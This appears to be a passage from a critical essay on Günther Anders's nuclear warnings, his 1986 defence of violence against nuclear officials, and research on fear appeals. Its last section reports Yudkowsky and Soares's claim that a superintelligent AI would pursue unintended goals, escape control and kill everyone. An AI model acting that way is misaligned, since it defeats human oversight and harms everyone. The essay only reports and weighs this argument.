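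The third objection is a good one. The Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin's death in 1953 and broke up in December 1991, a year before Anders died. A nuclear war fought to stop Stalinism would have killed many millions of people to prevent something that partly ended by itself. A follower of Jaspers could answer that the regime changed under nuclear threat, and perhaps because of it. Both philosophers mostly compared tyranny with extinction, although governments were choosing between risks. That choice depended on how much disarmament would raise the risk of conquest and lower the risk of war, which neither philosopher tried to estimate.

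The Göttingen physicists again took a more moderate position. They granted that mutual fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to preserve peace everywhere and freedom in part of the world, but they did not trust it to work for ever and thought its failure would be deadly. Anders could have said the same without giving up anything his argument needed.

He also left part of the charge unanswered. In thesis 4 he insists that the nuclear situation is everyone's enemy, and that peace campaigns must include the people on the other side. But in 1959 a Soviet citizen could not organise a march against Soviet bombs. Frightened citizens therefore put more pressure on Western governments than on the Soviet government, even if they feared both sides' bombs equally.

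### Exaggeration

Anders admitted that he exaggerated. In the introduction to *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, he says that some things stay invisible unless someone enlarges them, and he compares his method to the microscope and the telescope. He thought ordinary language makes the bomb look smaller than it is. In thesis 19, he objects even to the word "weapon". He argues that a weapon is a means to an end, and an end has to outlast the means, but nothing anyone might want from a nuclear war would survive it.

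Christian Dries, who heads a research centre on Anders in Freiburg, defends this method in *Exerzitien für die Endzeit* (2023). Dries argues that exaggeration is essential to it because it corrects a public habit of playing monstrous things down. He thinks that Anders's method has more to offer readers today than his particular doctrines. In a favourable review of the book, Bauer compares Anders with the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who said that only exaggeration could still convey truth.

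The comparison with a microscope has a weakness. A biologist knows the magnification and can work out the real size of a cell, but Anders's readers don't know how much he has enlarged the danger, and he seems to have lost track of it himself. After Chernobyl, he wrote an essay on lettuces, in which he describes people in Vienna who went on buying fresh vegetables and mocked the warnings about fallout ("Strontium or something? Show me!"). Anders took this as proof of general blindness. Costello counters with later research that found a lasting shift in European opinion after the accident and many people taking precautions with food. Anders, who was 83 and frail, had generalised from what he overheard in the shops.

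Bauer's more philosophical worry is that Anders, by describing the whole world as a single system of machines, leaves no room for an account of freedom or of a good life and can only demand that the species survive. The French philosopher Michaël Fœssel makes a related criticism of apocalyptic thinking in general. Dries and Walker add that anyone who focuses on a final nuclear catastrophe will easily overlook catastrophes that have already happened or are happening now.

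Exaggeration can make readers look at a danger they would rather ignore, but they cannot learn from it how large the danger is. Someone who overstates a danger because people fear it too little may cause excessive fear.

### Noah and the flood that has not come

Dries and Walker think people stopped listening to Anders partly because the apocalypse he described did not come. He had foreseen this difficulty and wrote a story about it in 1961, "Die beweinte Zukunft" ("The Mourned Future").

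In the story, Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds. One day he puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which only someone mourning a close relative may do. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He answers that many have died, and that the dead are the people in the crowd. When they ask when it happened, he says tomorrow. By the day after tomorrow, he explains, the flood will have happened and nobody will be left to mourn the dead, so he has come to mourn them in advance. That evening, after he has gone home, a carpenter comes to his house and offers to help build the ark so that the prophecy may become false. A roofer soon joins them.

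In a dissertation on the West German peace movement of 1979 to 1984, Warneke (2017) treats Anders's parable of Noah and Christa Wolf's novel about Cassandra as the movement's model stories. Cassandra foretells the fall of Troy and nobody believes her, whereas Anders's Noah gets people to act by speaking of the flood as if it had already happened.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 1941) built a theory on this idea, which he called enlightened doomsaying (*catastrophisme éclairé*) in a 2002 book. He retold the Noah story a few years later in a short work on tsunamis. Dupuy starts from the claim that people often know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe what they know. He blames this partly on their picturing the future as a set of branches, because a catastrophe on a branch they may never take does not seem real. He therefore proposes that people treat the future as fixed,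 with the catastrophe in it, and look back from there at what they should have done.

The proposal leads to a paradox. Suppose a prophet announces a future F, and people's reactions to the announcement lead to the future R(F). A forecast that takes their reactions into account is correct only if R(F) = F. If F is a nuclear war, and the people who hear of it prevent it, then R(F) is peace and the forecast was false. Dupuy avoids this by leaving a small chance, ε, that prevention fails. The catastrophe then remains part of the future, and people who see it there go on preventing it.

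This is clever, but ε is a small probability, and Dupuy set out to solve the problem that people dismiss mere possibilities. His advice may still help as an exercise of the imagination. But people who take it as a description of the future must regard as certain something they are working to prevent.

Critics also object that nobody can prove a prophet of catastrophe wrong. If the catastrophe comes, he was right, and if it doesn't, he can say that people listened. Anders invites this objection when he ends his theses of 1959 by saying that he wrote them so that they would not come true.

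The objection is fair to a prophet who offers nothing but his prophecy, but other evidence can test whether the danger was real and whether the warnings helped. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. Incidents like this support Anders on the first point. On the second, the historian Lawrence Wittner, whose work Costello summarises, found that officials were far more sensitive to anti-nuclear protest than they cared to admit. If Wittner is right, the people who raised the alarm deserve part of the credit, though it is very hard to say how much.

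Anders never said what would count as evidence against his warnings. In 1978, after a campaign he took part in, Austrians voted in a referendum not to open their finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Costello finds that even this success did not convince him that people's imagination had improved. In 1986 he told an audience that the first stage of what he had warned about had perhaps begun with Chernobyl.

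### Despair

Readers who take Anders seriously may conclude that nothing can be done. He ends his 1959 theses by recommending what he calls a cynical maxim to those paralysed by the likelihood of catastrophe: if we are in despair, what does it matter? Let us carry on as if we were not. He still liked the maxim twenty years later, and it became the title of his interview with Greffrath.

This is sensible practical advice, since people can work for something without expecting to succeed, as doctors do with patients who will probably die. But it is hard to reconcile with his demand for a fitting fear. If feelings ought to match the facts, despair might be the right response to a hopeless situation. Anders tells people to cultivate fear and disregard despair because fear makes them act and despair stops them. That is a reasonable ground, but it judges feelings by their effects rather than by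 whether they match the facts.

### From obstruction to violence

By the 1980s Anders had lost patience with peaceful protest. In 1983 two young activists invited him to a candlelit march, and he replied that they were turning rebellion into a procession and could do it without him. That year he also called for sabotage of the roads to nuclear sites.

Anders continues in this direction in his theses on Chernobyl, written for a congress of the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War that met in Cologne about a month after the accident of 26 April 1986. He argues that the line between military and peaceful nuclear energy is a deception, since both can kill everyone. He considers the supporters of nuclear power worse than President Truman, who ordered the attack on Hiroshima, because Truman did not know what he was doing and they do. He denies being an enemy of progress and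 calls his side the true conservatives, since they want to conserve the world. In the last thesis, he says that flowers, hunger strikes and human chains will not move those in power, and that people have to curtail that power. He counts as an accomplice anyone who rejects on principle the obstruction that protesters had practised at Wackersdorf, the site of a planned reprocessing plant in Bavaria.

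Anders went further in *State of Emergency and Self-Defense*, an interview with himself that appeared in the environmental magazine *natur* in December 1986. He argues that nuclear weapons and power stations threaten everyone with death, that people may use force in self-defence, and that the size of the threat puts this right above the law. He dismisses non-violent resistance as a "happening", theatre that only pretends to be action. He asks whether it would have been immoral to kill Hitler, and declares that today's Hitlers are more dangerous. When the imaginary interviewer asks whether the people responsible must be destroyed, Anders tells him not to play the fool. He insists that violence is only a last resort and that its goal is a state in which nobody needs it.

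The article caused an uproar, and Dries and Walker report that even close companions could not agree with him. *Gewalt, ja oder nein* (1987) collected an interview with Anders and replies from public figures, including Heinrich Albertz, a pastor and former mayor of West Berlin. Readers had reason to take the talk of violence literally, because in July 1986 the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, had murdered Karl Heinz Beckurts, a nuclear physicist and head of research at Siemens, together with his driver.

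Some scholars defend Anders against a literal reading. According to Costello, Eckhard Wittulski called the public reaction "Pavlovian" because both sides fixed on the word "violence" and ignored the argument leading up to it. Dries thinks Anders aimed to expose and dismantle the machinery that makes mass killing possible. This reading has some merit, but Anders did little to encourage it, and an interview he gave shortly before his death in 1992 is titled "I take nothing back".

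The argument from self-defence fails because self-defence normally requires an attack that is about to happen and a response that can stop it. Anders had always said that the nuclear danger was permanent, so it would justify violence at any time. Killing a minister or an engineer would not remove the danger either, because someone else would take over the job. Anders had also argued for thirty years that people in such jobs cannot grasp what they are doing, and in the theses of 1959 he counted the man who takes part in a nuclear attack among its victims. These views are hard to reconcile with his treating the same people as Hitlers by 1986. And if nobody is competent to decide on the end of humanity, it is unclear who would be competent to decide who should die to prevent it.

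He was also wrong to think that peaceful protest had achieved nothing. At Wyhl in south-west Germany, local people and outside groups stopped a nuclear power station by non-violent disruption. At Brokdorf, in the north, militant protesters appalled the local farmers, some of whom spread manure on their fields to keep the protesters away. The power company eventually finished the plant. In December 1987, a year after the article in *natur*, Ronald Reagan, whom Anders had named alongside Hitler, signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev to scrap all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

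## Does frightening people work? Research and later disputes over warnings

Anders wanted people to feel a fear that would drive them into the streets, and he assumed it would. Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology, notes in Real Life's *Balance of Terrors* that Anders did not share the common worry that admitting fear leads to defeatism and lethargy. Psychologists have been testing whether that worry is justified since the early 1950s by studying fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to change behaviour. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three versions of a lecture on tooth decay, and the most frightening version changed the students' habits least.

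### Threat and remedy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed what became the standard explanation, the "extended parallel process model". It holds that people who meet a frightening message judge both the threat (how bad it is and how likely it is to hit them) and the efficacy of the remedy (whether it works and whether they could carry it out). When both threat and efficacy seem high, people try to control the danger. When the threat seems high but the efficacy low, they try to control their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) gives looking for information and deciding to get vaccinated as examples of controlling the danger, and avoiding the message, rejecting it or playing the threat down as examples of controlling fear.

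This is a problem for Anders, because an ordinary citizen can do very little about nuclear weapons. It also suggests that apocalypse-blindness may instead be a reaction to fear, much like the psychic numbing that Lifton described. The man who puts down his newspaper and says "I know, I know" may have felt the danger for a moment and then suppressed the feeling. If so, frightening him more would only make him look away faster. Dupuy's advice to treat the catastrophe as certain looks risky too, since people who think nothing can avert it have no reason to act.

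### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, is the largest test of these ideas. It pooled results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages had a small average effect in the direction Anders expected, shifting attitudes, intentions and behaviour as intended by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the frightened group scored above the comparison group's average; with no effect, the figure would be 50%.

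Messages that assured people the remedy works, or that they could manage it, had about twice the effect of messages that did not (0.43 against 0.21). An experiment that Godwin Chu published in 1966 found an even larger difference. The frightening message changed behaviour by 0.36 standard deviations when efficacy was low, 0.52 when it was medium and 1.71 when it was high. Still, messages without any assurance did not backfire on average, although a strict version of the theory predicts that they would. This gives Anders's case only mild support, because smokers know they can stop smoking even if a poster doesn't mention it, while people who read about hydrogen bombs may know of no remedy.

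Anders's writing dwells on how terrible a nuclear war would be. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only the severity of a threat changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that also stressed that the threat could strike the recipient clearly changed behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). This suggests that campaigners should spend less time on the size of the catastrophe and more on the chance that it happens to the person listening.

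Anders also thought that people's fear should match the danger, which for the bomb meant enormous fear. The experiments provide no evidence that so much fear is useful. In 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones (−0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24), though the interval is wide enough to allow a modest gain or loss. Fear appeals also worked better when they asked for a single act, such as a vaccination, than when they asked for a repeated one (0.43 against 0.21), but Anders wanted people to prevent the catastrophe again every day.

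Anders also wanted people to fear for others. Few experiments have tested this, but the meta-analysis includes one by Powell from 1965, in which men heard about a threat to themselves, to their families or to the nation. The threat to the family shifted their attitudes by 0.84 standard deviations in the intended direction. The threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01), and the threat to the listener shifted attitudes in the opposite direction (−0.52). Each comparison had fewer than 30 men, so this is weak evidence, but it fits both Anders's hope that people can act out of fear for those they love and his complaint that this fear fades when the group gets large.

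In 2018 Gerjo Kok and four colleagues argued that the sound evidence does not support fear appeals. They said that frightening people changes behaviour only in rare circumstances, and that people who feel unable to act become defensive. They wanted experiments that compare threatening with non-threatening messages at both high and low efficacy and that measure what people do. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, answered with evidence on behaviour. In a trial that Brewer and Noar had published with others in 2016, about 2,100 American smokers spent four weeks carrying packs with either pictures of the harm or text warnings. Forty percent of those with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text.

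That answers the claim that such warnings never work, but Kok's complaint about the rest of the literature is fair. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviews 54 articles and finds that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference. Both sides of the 2018 dispute also agreed that threats do little, at best, for people who feel unable to act, unless something raises their confidence that they can.

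### Gloom about the climate

Climate change is closer to Anders's subject than smoking, because no individual can stop it and most of the victims will be other people. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024) tested eleven ways to encourage people to act on it, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a literary text. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could also do up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and the researchers paid to have a real tree planted for each page.

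The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1% (94% credible region 9.8 to 14.6), more than any other method. But it appeared to reduce tree planting, and to lower support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change. The tree-planting result may be misleading, because the methods that seemed to reduce planting also took the longest and participants may have run out of patience. Some of the negative effects remained, however, after the researchers adjusted for time. Anders told his readers to frighten their neighbours, so he would have seen some value in the sharing, but he expected the neighbours to do more than spread the alarm.

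Another method in the same experiment looks more like his moral stretching exercises. Participants wrote a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change now. This raised support for climate policies by 2.6% (2.0 to 3.2), the largest gain of the eleven methods, and it worked on almost everyone, including most sceptics. Participants who wrote the letter also planted fewer trees, perhaps again because of the time it took. The letter makes people picture someone who will live with the consequences, as Anders wanted. It also reminds them of something they can do, which a gloomy message may not.

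*Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examines 418 British participants in that experiment who had also rated how strongly they felt ten emotions. Those who felt more fear supported climate policies more, and those who felt more dread supported them less (standardised coefficients of 0.20 and −0.24). Neither feeling predicted how many trees people planted. The researchers suggest that dread may be fear that has become too intense to motivate anyone. This would fit Anders's view that fear should stir people rather than paralyse them, but the evidence is weak. Participants rated their feelings in general, at the end of the survey, so their fear may not have been about the climate. Fear and dread also tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate, and all ten emotions plus gender explained only about 5% of the differences in support.

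People may also resent attempts to frighten them. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants given no special preparation rated doom-laden climate headlines as more manipulative than ordinary ones (4.40 against 3.31). Those who found the doom headlines more manipulative also intended to do less for the environment, and the researchers advise campaigners to reconsider such headlines.

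Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt that the headlines were to blame. Half of the participants first watched a video warning them about emotional manipulation, and they rated the doom headlines almost a point more manipulative than the other group did, at 5.34. If seeing manipulation makes people less willing to act, their intentions to act should have been about 0.12 lower on the five-point scale, but they were about the same as the other group's (3.32 against 3.28). More likely, people who already care little about the climate are quicker to call a headline manipulative. Right-leaning participants, for example, rated even the ordinary headlines 4.00, against 2.71 from left-leaning ones.

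### Lasting fear

Anders wanted people to train themselves, over years, to fear for everyone, and little of this evidence concerns that kind of fear. In about four fifths of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message. Most of the messages warned of personal harms such as disease, drugs or road accidents, and only 13 of the samples dealt with the environment or society. Researchers measured how afraid participants were in only 71 of the 248 samples, so the rest show the effects of frightening messages but not whether fear caused them. Experiments of this kind could not easily test what Anders proposed, because researchers can't randomly assign people to years of moral training.

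In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed surveys of Americans. Most thought that a nuclear war would be horrible and that they would not survive it, yet they seldom worried about it. They favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons but did nothing to bring one about. Activists thought about the danger more often and also believed that citizens acting together could prevent a war. This supports Anders on the importance of keeping the danger in mind, but it suggests that he overlooked people's need for a reason to think that protest works. His advice to carry on as if one were not in despair is a poor substitute for such a reason. The surveys can't show whether people join a movement because they already feel effective or come to feel effective after joining.

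President Reagan was one frightened viewer who had the power to act. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". His first response was to conclude both that the country needed a deterrent and that there must never be a nuclear war. It is impossible to say how much the film contributed to the missile treaty he signed four years later.

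### Warnings of extinction from AI

The argument over frightening people has returned with artificial intelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody knows how to give an AI system the goals its makers intend. They think a system much more intelligent than humans would therefore probably pursue other goals, and would kill everyone in the process. They call for an international ban on building such a system. A few months earlier, in the essay *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger*, Soares had argued that people who believe this should say so plainly. In his experience, listeners take the warning more seriously from someone who treats it as sensible than from someone who seems embarrassed by it. Anders similarly wanted people to fear the danger without being afraid of mockery.

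Opponents call such warnings fearmongering. A critic in The Wire Science considers the risk low because there is no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that escapes all control. The critic also asks "why Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that AI companies have less to lose by talking about a hypothetical threat than about the harm they already do. The description of the technology is out of date, since AI systems now do far more than imitate human writing. The suspicion about motives is reasonable when a company's chief executive gives the warning, though a self-interested warning can still be true. The suspicion doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the companies' main project.

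The claim that warnings of extinction distract the public from present harms is easier to test. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments in which they showed 10,800 participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Throughout, participants worried more about these present problems than about catastrophe. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes had described the extinction scenario as "sci-fi doom", so she was unlikely to have been biased in favour of this result. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi says that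 public debate should not treat the two concerns as "either-or". However, these experiments with headlines do not show how warnings affect legislators, who have limited time and may well neglect one problem for another.

People can accept a warning and still do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and communications, argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public. They think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the end of humanity with their own lives. They find that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits the evidence that people respond to threats that could affect them personally. But a campaign that only mentions jobs may win support for policies that protect jobs without helping to prevent extinction.

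The fear-appeal research suggests that campaigners should state the danger and add a remedy that people believe in. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban, which governments would have to enact. Their readers also need to know what they can do to help bring it about, and why it might succeed.

Robert Bellafiore, writing in Compact, applies Anders to this dispute. He notes that employees of AI companies warn of a threat to humanity while they build the machines that pose it. He thinks this would not have surprised Anders, though most observers find it absurd. Bellafiore compares an engineer who releases a dangerous model to Claude Eatherly, for whom the Hiroshima mission was just another flight. The comparison fits engineers who never think about the consequences better than those who talk about them constantly, since the second group can hardly have failed to notice the danger.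 Competition between companies is a simpler explanation for why they keep building. Dawsey, who also connects Anders with AI, criticises Anders for paying too little attention to competition and profit.

The larger difference is that in 1956 everyone knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, so Anders could assume that his readers had the facts and lacked only the fear. With AI, informed people disagree about whether the danger of extinction is real. Someone who isn't afraid may have failed to imagine it, but he may also have followed the argument and rejected one of its steps, in which case it would be unfair to call him blind.

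Bellafiore also treats AI as Anders treated the bomb, as a fact that nobody can undo. That is true of existing AI systems, but the superintelligent machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear has not been built, and they are asking governments to prevent its construction. Anders began his warnings eleven years after Hiroshima, when he could only ask people never to use the bomb again.
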